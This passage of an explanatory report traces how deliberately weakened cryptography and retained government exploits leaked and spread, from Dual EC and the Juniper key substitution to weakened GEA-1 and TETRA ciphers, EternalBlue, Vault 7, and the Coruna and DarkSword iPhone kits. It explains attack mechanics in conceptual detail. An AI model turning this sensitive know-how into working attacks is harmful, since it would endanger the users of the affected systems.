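The longer nonces mattered just as much. To recover the state, an attacker needs at least about 26 of the 32 bytes of an x-coordinate, because each missing byte multiplies the possibilities by 256. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes missing, or 2⁹⁶ possibilities. A 32-byte nonce contains 30 bytes from one output and two from the next, so the attacker has to guess only two bytes, or 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no cryptographic advantage in nonces longer than 20 bytes, and an earlier scan of the internet had found that most VPN devices used 20-byte nonces.

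*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier technical version of the work by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, describes the attacker's search. About half of the candidates are x-coordinates of points on the curve. For each of these, the attacker multiplies the point by d to get a possible next state, then calculates the output that state would produce. If the first two bytes of that output match the last two bytes of the nonce, the attacker keeps the candidate. It is extremely rare for more than three candidates to remain.

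From there the attacker runs the generator forward to the private key that the router used for its Diffie-Hellman exchange, calculates the session keys and reads the traffic. The generator does not run backwards, so this works only if the router made the nonce before the private key. It usually did, because it filled its queue of nonces before its queues of keys. An eavesdropper could therefore often decrypt a connection without having seen any other.

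The team tested this on a Juniper SSG 550M that they had bought. They chose their own Q, for which they knew d, and put it in the firmware along with matching test values and a new checksum. They then set up three VPN gateways that authenticated users in different ways, connected to each, and recorded the packets. They decrypted each connection using only its own packets. In the older version of the key-exchange protocol, a strong password shared in advance between the two ends would have prevented this, although many real passwords are weak enough to guess. In the newer version, the password doesn't prevent decryption.

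### Replacing the key

Sometime before August 2012, somebody with access to Juniper's source code changed the x-coordinate of Q. They also changed the stored answer that the software uses to test its generator, so that the test would still pass. Checkoway and colleagues found no other change related to decrypting VPN traffic.

The toy generator shows why this is enough. Suppose an intruder leaves P at 10 and replaces Q = 5 with Q = 20. The new secret is 5, because 20⁵ leaves 10. With the state at 4, the generator now outputs 20⁴, which leaves 12. Its next state is still 18, because only P determines it. The intruder calculates 12⁵, which leaves 18, the next state. Anyone with the old secret calculates 12³, gets 3, and can no longer predict the output.

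An attacker can therefore take over a system of this kind without stealing a key. Most arguments about exceptional access concern how well the custodians guard the secret, and most of the confidence in NOBUS depends on that. At Juniper, the takeover would have worked even if the old d had been perfectly guarded or nobody had known it. The intruder needed only to replace the public half, which sits in the product's code and which nobody had thought of as a secret.

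Anyone who can edit a company's source code can plant whatever backdoor they like, and by April 2013 someone had also planted a fixed password in ScreenOS that gave administrator access to anyone who typed it. But anyone who finds a fixed password can use it, and they have to log in to the device to do so. The new Q worked only for the holder of the new d, who could listen from a distance without touching the router. The output also looked as random as before, so no test of the generator could have exposed the change. Building the same capability into a product that lacked it would have required much larger changes to the code, which a reviewer would have been more likely to notice.

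Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. Fortune (2015) reported that the company had received no reports of hackers exploiting the flaws, and that the FBI was said to be investigating. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody exploited them, because Juniper warned in its notice that there was no way to detect whether anyone had used the decryption flaw. The researchers' test shows that the holder of d could read the traffic, but nobody has shown publicly whose traffic the intruders read, or how much.

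Juniper's first repair restored its old Q. This locked out the intruders but would have let back in anyone who held the d for that Q. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' results.

### What is proved about the NSA and Juniper

The mathematics proves that whoever generated the points in the standard could have kept d, but not that the NSA did. Nobody has published d or a document that contains it. The main evidence is a September 2013 New York Times article based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The article refers to a 2006 standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. It does not name Dual EC, but the description matches Shumow and Ferguson's result and no other.

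NIST then withdrew its recommendation and asked outside experts to review how it had adopted the standard. Menn reported their conclusions in July 2014 in *Experts report potential software "back doors" in U.S. standards*. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, thought an NSA backdoor "almost certain" and called the internal history of Dual EC a "smoking gun". Ed Felten, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that the NSA might not remain the only one able to use it. NIST's acting director agreed that the institute had to strengthen its own cryptographic expertise. Rivest's conclusion seems right, because an honest designer could easily have ruled out the suspicion by deriving Q from a published phrase, and the NSA never explained where its Q came from.

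The same experts also distrusted other parameters that the NSA had supplied, though suspicion of one of these has since weakened. NIST's standard elliptic curves, including P-256, come from starting values called seeds, whose origin was unexplained for 25 years. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an internal model at the AI company Anthropic traced them in October 2026 to lrand48, an ordinary random-number function of the 1990s, started from the computer's clock. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* adds that the published seed for P-256 was candidate number 1,842 in a run dated 16 August 1997, and that the NSA apparently took the first candidate that produced a valid curve. This makes it unlikely that the NSA searched for a secretly weak curve.

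The finding does not rule out a backdoor in Dual EC, because the seeds determine the curve and the backdoor depends on how two points on that curve are related. The origin of P-256's base point, which Dual EC uses as P, is still unexplained. This matters less than it might appear to, because someone who wants to know d can start from any P, even one chosen honestly, and calculate a suitable Q.

The firmware proves that Juniper's 2008 release contained everything an attacker who knew d would need. As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made the changes in that release. Checkoway and colleagues regard them as the most consequential part of the affair, though most press coverage concentrated on the intruders. The firmware can't show why the engineers made the changes, and they may have been innocent. Programmers often share variables carelessly, and a queue of ready-made nonces speeds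 up connections. But the combination of changes in one release looks suspicious. Juniper has not explained how it generated its Q or whom it consulted, even after a congressional hearing. In October 2013 it told customers that it used Dual EC safely, with its own points and with X9.31 as a second stage. At that time, the firmware it was shipping contained the intruders' Q and did not run the X9.31 stage.

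Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details* reported in September 2021 that the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency, had insisted on Dual EC and tied some future contracts to it. Its anonymous sources were an official and three Juniper employees, who said that some engineers had been concerned but that the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. The account explains why Juniper adopted a dubious generator when it had better ones, but not the bug that exposed the raw output or the longer nonces. The department declined to comment, and the NSA would not address the allegations, according to Slashdot's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts To Clear With New Details*.

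The identification of the intruders also relies on second-hand accounts. Juniper told members of Congress in July 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism the NSA created, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. The NSA may have had its own account. It told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the incident, but later said it could not find the report.

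### Whether outsiders could calculate the secret

Even if d is never leaked or stolen, it is safe only while nobody can calculate it from the public points. That became harder to assume in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These flaws are as old as the algorithms themselves, because they are mathematical and not mistakes in a particular program. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

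The statement does not name the algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of algorithms built on different mathematics. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The British cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is valid but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

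If Prince's assumption holds for the discrete logarithm on P-256, anyone with the method could calculate the d for each Q (the NSA's, Juniper's and the intruders') and decrypt VPN traffic recorded a decade ago. The backdoor would hardly matter for present-day traffic, because the same method would break ordinary elliptic-curve keys directly. An agency that plants a backdoor like Dual EC relies on the underlying mathematical problem staying hard for as long as the messages need to stay secret.

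### Export-grade keys: FREAK and Logjam

Other weakened systems rely on short keys rather than a secret. Their designers made the keys short enough for a government with large computers to try them all, and trusted that others would lack the computing power to do the same. Michael Hayden's "four acres" argument relies on this resource barrier, but computing power gets cheaper every year.

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the encryption that companies could sell abroad, typically to 40-bit keys for ordinary ciphers and 512-bit keys for RSA. An RSA key is a product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it can decrypt what it protects. The protocol that secures web connections (SSL, later TLS) included these "export-grade" options so that American and foreign software could communicate. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers kept supporting the export-grade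 options.

In 1999 researchers needed several months and a few hundred computers to factor a 512-bit number for the first time. By 2015 Luke Valenta, Nadia Heninger and colleagues could do it in under four hours on rented machines, for $75.

A team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at Inria, the French computing institute, worked with Microsoft researchers to test TLS software by sending it messages in the wrong order. In March 2015 they announced the FREAK attack, in which an attacker on the path between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The website replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key. The browser should reject the short key because it never asked for one, but Apple's and Microsoft's software and the widely used OpenSSL library all accepted it. The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter the session.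 Many servers reused one short key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and intercept connections for weeks.

The University of Michigan scanned web servers and found that about 37% of those with browser-trusted certificates still offered export-grade RSA keys. Among the million most popular domains, the share was nearly 10%.

Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues published that May in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, does the same to Diffie-Hellman. The weakness was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the type of key exchange it had agreed to, so the browser could not tell that an attacker had requested the 512-bit prime it received. After a week of computing on one such prime, the team could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers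 used that prime, this one calculation exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

Both teams demonstrated the attacks themselves, but neither had caught criminals using them. Browser makers began to refuse short keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, told developers in May 2015 never to agree to export-grade encryption. In the 2018 version of TLS, the server signs the entire opening exchange, so an attacker can't alter it unnoticed.

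The export rules were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but fifteen years after they were relaxed, they endangered anyone who visited one of these websites, including Americans. The old options remained partly because of compatibility. Server operators had no particular reason to remove an option that no current browser requested, and nobody was responsible for checking that the old options were gone.

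### GEA-1 and TEA1

A website's owner could at least look up which keys the server supported, but the buyers of two European ciphers could not make a similar check because the ciphers were secret.

GEA-1 used a 64-bit key to encrypt mobile data on GPRS, the system that first gave many phones internet access. In 2021 Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues published the first public analysis of the cipher, having obtained its design from a source they did not name. GEA-1 fills three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits from the key and combines their contents to produce the encrypting stream. Two of the registers together hold 64 bits and should have 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can try all of those and look up the remaining register in a table prepared in advance.

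The researchers then built a million random variants of the cipher, and none came close to losing as much strength. They concluded that the designers had deliberately limited the cipher's strength to 40 bits. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which was responsible for the cipher, more or less confirmed this to the news site Motherboard, saying that it had followed the export regulations of the time. Phones were not supposed to support GEA-1 after 2013, but the researchers found it in several later models, including some from Apple and Samsung.

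TEA1 belongs to TETRA, another ETSI standard, which police forces, emergency services and industrial operators use for radio communication. Tweakers' *Onderzoekers vinden kwetsbaarheden in radio-encryptiestandaard van C2000* reports that the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue needed several zero-days to extract the secret ciphers from the protected part of a Motorola radio. The researchers found that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, and they cracked it in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. They made the discovery in 2021 but withheld it until 2023 so that manufacturers could prepare fixes.

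Each missing bit halves the work of trying every key, so the loss is larger than the bit count alone would make it seem. GEA-1 loses 24 bits, which cuts an attacker's work by a factor of 2²⁴, and TEA1 loses 48. The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys per second. Its last row covers a cipher variant for police radios that the same Dutch firm disclosed in 2025.

| Cipher | Stated key | Effective strength | Work reduced by a factor of | Time to try every key, as stated | Time to try every key, in fact |
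|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2²⁴ (17 million) | 585 years | 18 minutes |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) | 38 million years | 4 seconds |
| TETRA end-to-end variant | 128 bits | 56 bits | 2⁷² (4.7 sextillion) | 10²² years | 2.3 years |

ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" for TEA1. It said that it had drawn up TETRA's security standards with national security agencies, and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. That reasonably explains why the cipher is weak, but not why customers had to learn from hackers that its 80-bit key was effectively 32 bits. Customers who know that a cipher is weak can add a second layer of encryption or keep sensitive matters off the radio. In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish the TETRA ciphers, which at least allows outsiders to check them.

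Export policy determined who received which version. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* explains that TEA3 goes to police forces outside Europe in countries the EU considers friendly, while public-safety agencies and militaries in countries such as Iran can get only TEA1. But companies also sold TEA1 for commercial use, and operators in the United States and elsewhere use it to connect equipment on pipelines, railways and electric grids. Nobody has published a count of the affected systems. The weakness was presumably meant to let Western agencies listen to unfriendly governments, but it also exposed some of their own countries' infrastructure to anyone with a suitable radio and a laptop.

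According to Tweakers, the Snowden documents showed the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, trying to target TETRA equipment. This makes it plausible that the two agencies were among the intended users of the shortened key, but it doesn't establish that they used it. There is also no public case of a criminal or a hostile state decrypting TEA1 traffic. Such a case would be hard to find, because an eavesdropper who only listens sends nothing the network could record.

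### The recommended remedy for police radio

After the 2023 disclosure, ETSI advised TETRA users who needed more security to add end-to-end encryption, according to Briefly's *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. This layer encrypts speech in the sender's radio and decrypts it only in the receiver's, so a weak cipher on the radio link matters less. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that intelligence agencies and special forces use end-to-end encryption.

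Midnight Blue examined that layer next. According to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*, its researchers spent about a year on the work and another six months warning those affected. They published the results in August 2025. They extracted the end-to-end cipher from a radio made by the British manufacturer Sepura. One variant uses AES-128, a standard cipher that nobody has broken in practice, but reduces its key from 128 bits to 56 before encrypting. In their abstract for the hacker camp WHY2025, the researchers call the variant intentionally weakened.

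A 56-bit key is much stronger than TEA1's 32-bit key, and a laptop could not break it in a minute, but it is still inadequate for special forces. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A thousand of the machines assumed in the table would take less than a day.

heise online's *Digital public authority radio* notes that the finding concerns one implementation. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, thinks the weakness looks deliberate, and quotes a WIRED report that it is unclear who uses this variant or whether any of those users know about the flaw. Deliberate weakening is the most likely explanation, since a programmer would not discard 72 bits of a key by accident. Export control would again be an obvious motive.

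The researchers also found that anyone can insert false speech into an end-to-end encrypted channel without knowing the key, and that listeners can't distinguish it from a genuine call. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) lists this alongside an inadequate fix for one of the 2023 flaws, one that lets an attacker recover the stream that encrypts a message. These look more like ordinary design mistakes than backdoors. A police force that added the end-to-end layer because of TEA1 would probably find the shortened key harder to notice, because the radio works normally, its cipher has a respected name, and the researchers learned about the missing bits only by extracting and reading the device's software.

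## Government exploits that were stolen, sold and copied

Anyone can buy a radio or router that contains a weakened cipher and take it apart. A retained exploit is harder to get hold of. The flaw it uses is in everyone's phone or computer, but the exploit itself is a set of files on a private network, and its holder decides who sees them. Exploits should therefore be easier to guard than the backdoors in Juniper's routers or in police radios, but they can still leak, because files are easy to copy and the holder has to send an exploit to somebody else's device to use it.

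### From the finder to the target

Agencies find some flaws themselves and buy exploits for others. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why they don't just share exploits with each other. The NSA wants exploits that will stay secret for years, and it is reluctant to lend them to the FBI, which runs shorter operations and may have to defend its methods in court. Many smaller agencies want exploits but lack the skills to make them, so private companies supply them. An exploit can leak at this stage, because the supplier's staff have copies and an independent seller can sell the same exploit twice.

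The agency then decides whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw, a decision that involves a formal review in the United States. If it keeps the flaw secret, it has to store the exploit, and developers have to keep testing and adapting the code because the software changes often. They usually do this on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet. An air gap keeps out hackers, but an employee can still copy the exploit to a portable drive, and nothing will be missing afterwards.

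Using the exploit carries a different risk, because the agency has to send it to the target's device, where the target or a security company may record it. If the agency has shared the exploit with allies or police forces, its secrecy also depends on how carefully they handle it. Someone else may also find the same flaw. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the exploit is much less useful to a spy whose targets keep their phones up to date, so whoever holds it has less reason to guard it. It still works against people who haven't installed the fix, and criminals can make money by using it on them.

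### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows' network file sharing. It let an attacker run code on any vulnerable computer they could reach, without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some of them had considered the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft. The NSA told the company only after someone stole the exploit, as TechRadar's *iPhones targeted by 'new and powerful' malware* also recounts.

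The thieves, or someone they supplied, called themselves the Shadow Brokers. They first appeared in August 2016, when they published NSA tools for attacking firewalls and tried to auction the rest. In January 2017 they advertised a set of Windows tools. On 14 March Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and on 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for free.

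On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers without human help, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The ransoms came to only about $140,000. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day after noticing that the program tried to contact a web address nobody owned. He registered the address, and copies that could reach it shut down. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

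NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, which had hacked the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files. It spread through company networks with EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit, EternalRomance. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

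Only part of those losses can be attributed to the NSA's exploits. NotPetya would have done a great deal of harm with stolen passwords alone, and nobody has worked out how much the exploits added. The link to the NSA is much stronger for WannaCry, which relied on EternalBlue to spread.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and called on them to report the ones they find. In the NSA's defense, a patch was available before either attack, and most WannaCry victims had not installed it. The NSA's warning probably prevented something worse, but the agency gave it because it had lost the exploit. If the Shadow Brokers had published without advertising first, or if the NSA had not known what was missing, every Windows computer with file sharing exposed would have been open to attack in April.

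How the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools is still unknown. The FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, in August 2016 and found that he had taken home a huge amount of classified material over two decades. A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2019, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

### The CIA's Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing a collection it called Vault 7 on 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch. The files came from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and described tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code at first, so readers learned what the tools could do but couldn't use them. This is probably why nothing like WannaCry followed. The CIA still lost the use of many tools, since manufacturers could look for the flaws and targets could look for signs of an attack.

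The agency's own task force reported on the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in June 2020. The task force estimated that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It blamed the centre's culture of putting new tools ahead of protecting existing ones. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the centre did not limit access to most of its sensitive tools to employees who needed them. It had no effective control over removable drives, and it left old data available to users indefinitely.

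The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks published the files. The task force admitted that if the thief had secretly given them to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer at the centre, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the theft and other crimes. Most of what the public knows about stolen government exploits comes from thieves who wanted attention, which a spy would try to avoid.

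### Buckeye and copying from use

The security company Symantec reported in May 2019 that a Chinese group had been using NSA tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and others call it APT3. US prosecutors have charged three people whom researchers connect with it.

Symantec's evidence was a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an attacker continuing access to a Windows computer after an exploit has compromised it. Buckeye used its version on 31 March 2016 against a target in Hong Kong, and about an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium. It later attacked organisations in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. The group installed DoublePulsar with its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws. EternalRomance also used one of these flaws, and Microsoft did not know about the other until Symantec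 reported it in September 2018.

Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an NSA attack on a network it was watching and rebuilt the tools from what it captured. The company also considered that the group may have broken into a poorly protected NSA server or got the tools from an insider. Two details favour the first explanation. Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the version the Shadow Brokers published, and the group never seems to have used the NSA's larger framework for running such tools, which it would probably have obtained too from a server or an insider. This inference could be wrong because it relies on what Buckeye did not use.

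Another case makes this more plausible. In 2021 the security company Check Point reported that a different Chinese group, APT31, had cloned an NSA exploit for Windows and used it from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017.

Copying of this kind is a problem for NOBUS even if an agency's own security is perfect. Each time an agency uses an exploit against a competent adversary, it risks giving that adversary a working example. Agencies know this, so they save their best exploits for important targets, but those targets often belong to rival intelligence services, which are best able to learn from an attack.

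### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the United States and its close allies. He is an Australian who once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, and in 2016 he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he had "super user" access to Trenchant's air-gapped network and could see its tools, its logs and everything its users did.

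In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that the broker has offered up to $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones, and promises to sell only to customers outside NATO. Operation Zero agreed to pay him about $240,000 for the first exploit. Later contracts included one for $2 million, signed in December 2023.

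The contracts resembled ordinary software deals. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes an initial payment after the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. In one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. These terms made his position at Trenchant more valuable, because exploits need repairs when the target software changes, and he still had access to the people and code needed to make them.

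He stole the code by copying it from Trenchant's network in Washington and Sydney onto a portable hard drive. He then moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or the company before sending it on. In all he sold eight components. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). Prosecutors noted that he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same years.

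In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant had just made Williams general manager, and it put him in charge of the employee investigating the leak. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The following February, Williams told a developer at the London office by video call that the company was suspending him, and it later fired him. The developer told TechCrunch that colleagues had heard he was suspected of leaking exploits for Google Chrome, although he worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors accused Williams of standing by while a subordinate took the blame.

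Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a contract for another $500,000 and sent the code days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the theft. In an interview on 2 July he told them how an insider could get code off the network without setting off an alarm. On 6 August the agents showed him their evidence, and he admitted that he had taken code that way.

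Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for. A later judgment, reported by Zero Day, brought the compensation he owes to $11.3 million. Prosecutors had sought $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing in the criminal case.

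The harm to anyone else is hard to judge. Prosecutors argued that the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, but they never named the software the exploits attacked, and the court sealed the statements from Trenchant and the intelligence agencies about the damage. Williams's lawyer replied that the tools were commercial products, not classified, and that his client had picked those he thought least likely to do harm. He added that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the Russian government would get them. This last point is unconvincing because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says Operation Zero publicly advertised that government as a customer.

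The buyer, Operation Zero, sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a Treasury statement that MeriTalk quotes. The Treasury did not name the user. The people it sanctioned along with the broker's owner include a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. This shows how close the trade in exploits for spies can be to ordinary crime, though it does not show that Trickbot received any of Williams's code.

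Uren considers the leak almost as serious as one from an intelligence agency, but he doubts that governments can do without contractors and expects governments to demand tighter personnel security from them instead. He also says secrets are arguably less likely to leak from the agencies themselves, though that is not obvious after the EternalBlue and Vault 7 leaks. A stricter background check might not have caught Williams, who came from an intelligence agency and had done the same work for years. Keeping Trenchant's logs out of its senior staff's control and having an outsider investigate the leak would have helped more.

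### Coruna's route in 2025

In 2025, at least three groups used Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. It contains 23 exploits, which combine into five complete chains. An attacker needs a chain because a phone has several layers of defence. Each chain starts when the owner opens a web page. An exploit runs code inside the browser, and others break out of the browser and take over the operating system. The kit covers phones running iOS 13, released in September 2019, up to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

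Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that in February 2025 Google captured part of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using in highly targeted attacks. That summer, Google found the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and sellers of industrial equipment. The code attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular area, and Google attributes the attacks to a suspected Russian espionage group that it labels UNC6353. At the end of the year, the full kit appeared on a very large number of fake Chinese finance websites run by a profit-seeking group in China. These sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location.

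So each user Google identified targeted more people than the last. The criminals also changed what the kit did once it was on a phone. Their software searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the series of words that can unlock a cryptocurrency wallet, and it could decode QR codes in saved pictures.

Google does not know how the kit moved between these groups, but its researchers think the pattern suggests an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. On one scam website, the criminals had installed the debug version, in which the developers' internal names were still readable, and Google learned from it that the kit was called Coruna. Developers normally keep debug versions to themselves, so this suggests that somebody passed the kit along with its working files, and that the criminals had not merely copied what an earlier attacker sent to victims.

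The evidence about who made Coruna includes detailed notes in its code, written in native English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told Wired that the tool had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled others publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes both reports. The former employees knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously and nobody has published documents to support them. The notes would fit an Australian or British author as well as an American one, and Trenchant grew out of two Australian firms.

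The public evidence does not show whether Williams sold all, part or none of the Coruna kit. He ran Trenchant and sold exploits to a Russian broker during the relevant years, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna. Schneier on Security writes that it "seems" an employee sold the kit to the Russian government. But the court documents show a sale to a broker, and prosecutors have never disclosed what any of the eight components did. Coruna's earliest known user was also a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian spy. The kit could equally have leaked from one of Trenchant's legitimate customers or from another employee.

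### The undocumented feature in Apple's chips

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that somebody was spying on its own employees' iPhones, and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. After analysing the Coruna kit, its researchers reported in *Coruna* that one of the kit's five exploits for the core of the operating system was an updated version of one used in Triangulation.

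After examining the code, Kaspersky rejected the possibility that other programmers had written their own exploits for the Triangulation flaws, whose details had been public for years. All five exploits came from the same source code, and two of them dated from after the discovery of Triangulation. The old exploit also checked for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023, although the flaws it used had been fixed in the software those processors ran. The checks make sense only if the developers added them for newer exploits and then rebuilt everything together. Somebody with the original source code was therefore still maintaining the kit in late 2023.

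The Triangulation exploit got past a hardware protection for the iPhone's memory by using control registers in Apple's chips that no public document described and that Apple's own software did not use. Kaspersky guessed in December 2023 that Apple's engineers or the factory had used these registers for testing or debugging, or that Apple had included them by mistake. Kaspersky did not know how the attackers had learned of them.

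If the guess about testing is right, the feature resembles the forgotten test accounts that programmers leave in routers. Russia's security service offered a more sinister explanation in June 2023, when it accused Apple of working with the NSA. It published no evidence, and Apple denied the accusation. Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update that July. Any company would have done this once the feature was discovered, whether or not it had helped the NSA, so the fix is little evidence of the feature's origin.

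### DarkSword goes online

The next kit, DarkSword, reached the public faster. It attacks iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 through six flaws, three of which attackers used before Apple had fixed them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it to several users from November 2025 onward. One group lured people in Saudi Arabia to a fake Snapchat website. Two customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, used it in Turkey and Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna later put DarkSword on Ukrainian websites.

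None of these users seems to have written the kit. The Russian-speaking operators left a comment in their copy saying, in effect, that they should set a certain setting if it was still needed, so they apparently did not know whether the rest of the program depended on it. The copy used in Saudi Arabia sometimes sent the wrong exploit for the phone's version of iOS, an error absent from copies used elsewhere. Google concluded that all of the users had adapted a common set of code from the same developers, whom nobody has publicly identified. DarkSword may never have belonged to a government agency, although surveillance companies sell this kind of product mainly to governments.

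Google and two security companies described the DarkSword exploit kit on 18 March 2026. AppleInsider reported that somebody posted a newer version on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, on 23 March. Matthias Frielingsdorf, another iVerify co-founder, warned that the exploits would work immediately and required no knowledge of iOS. The kit is written entirely in JavaScript, the language of ordinary web pages, which made it easier for others to read and alter. CyberScoop reported that hundreds of millions of iPhones could be vulnerable.

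Criminals took up DarkSword within months. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) summarises an iVerify report in which criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency accounted for three-quarters of detections. One person's phone became infected when an advertisement loaded in Instagram. Another operation bought expired web addresses from which online shops still loaded code, and used them to send some shoppers to pages containing DarkSword. The sites involved received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but nobody has published a count of infections.

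*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal business built around such kits. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein connected it with more than 480 advertising domains aimed at people in over 47 countries. Loading the page behind the advertisement was enough to compromise a vulnerable iPhone. The operators' software checked the phone's version of iOS, chose Coruna, DarkSword or one of two other kits to match, and credited each stolen wallet to the advertising campaign that had brought in the victim.

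### Whom the patches protect

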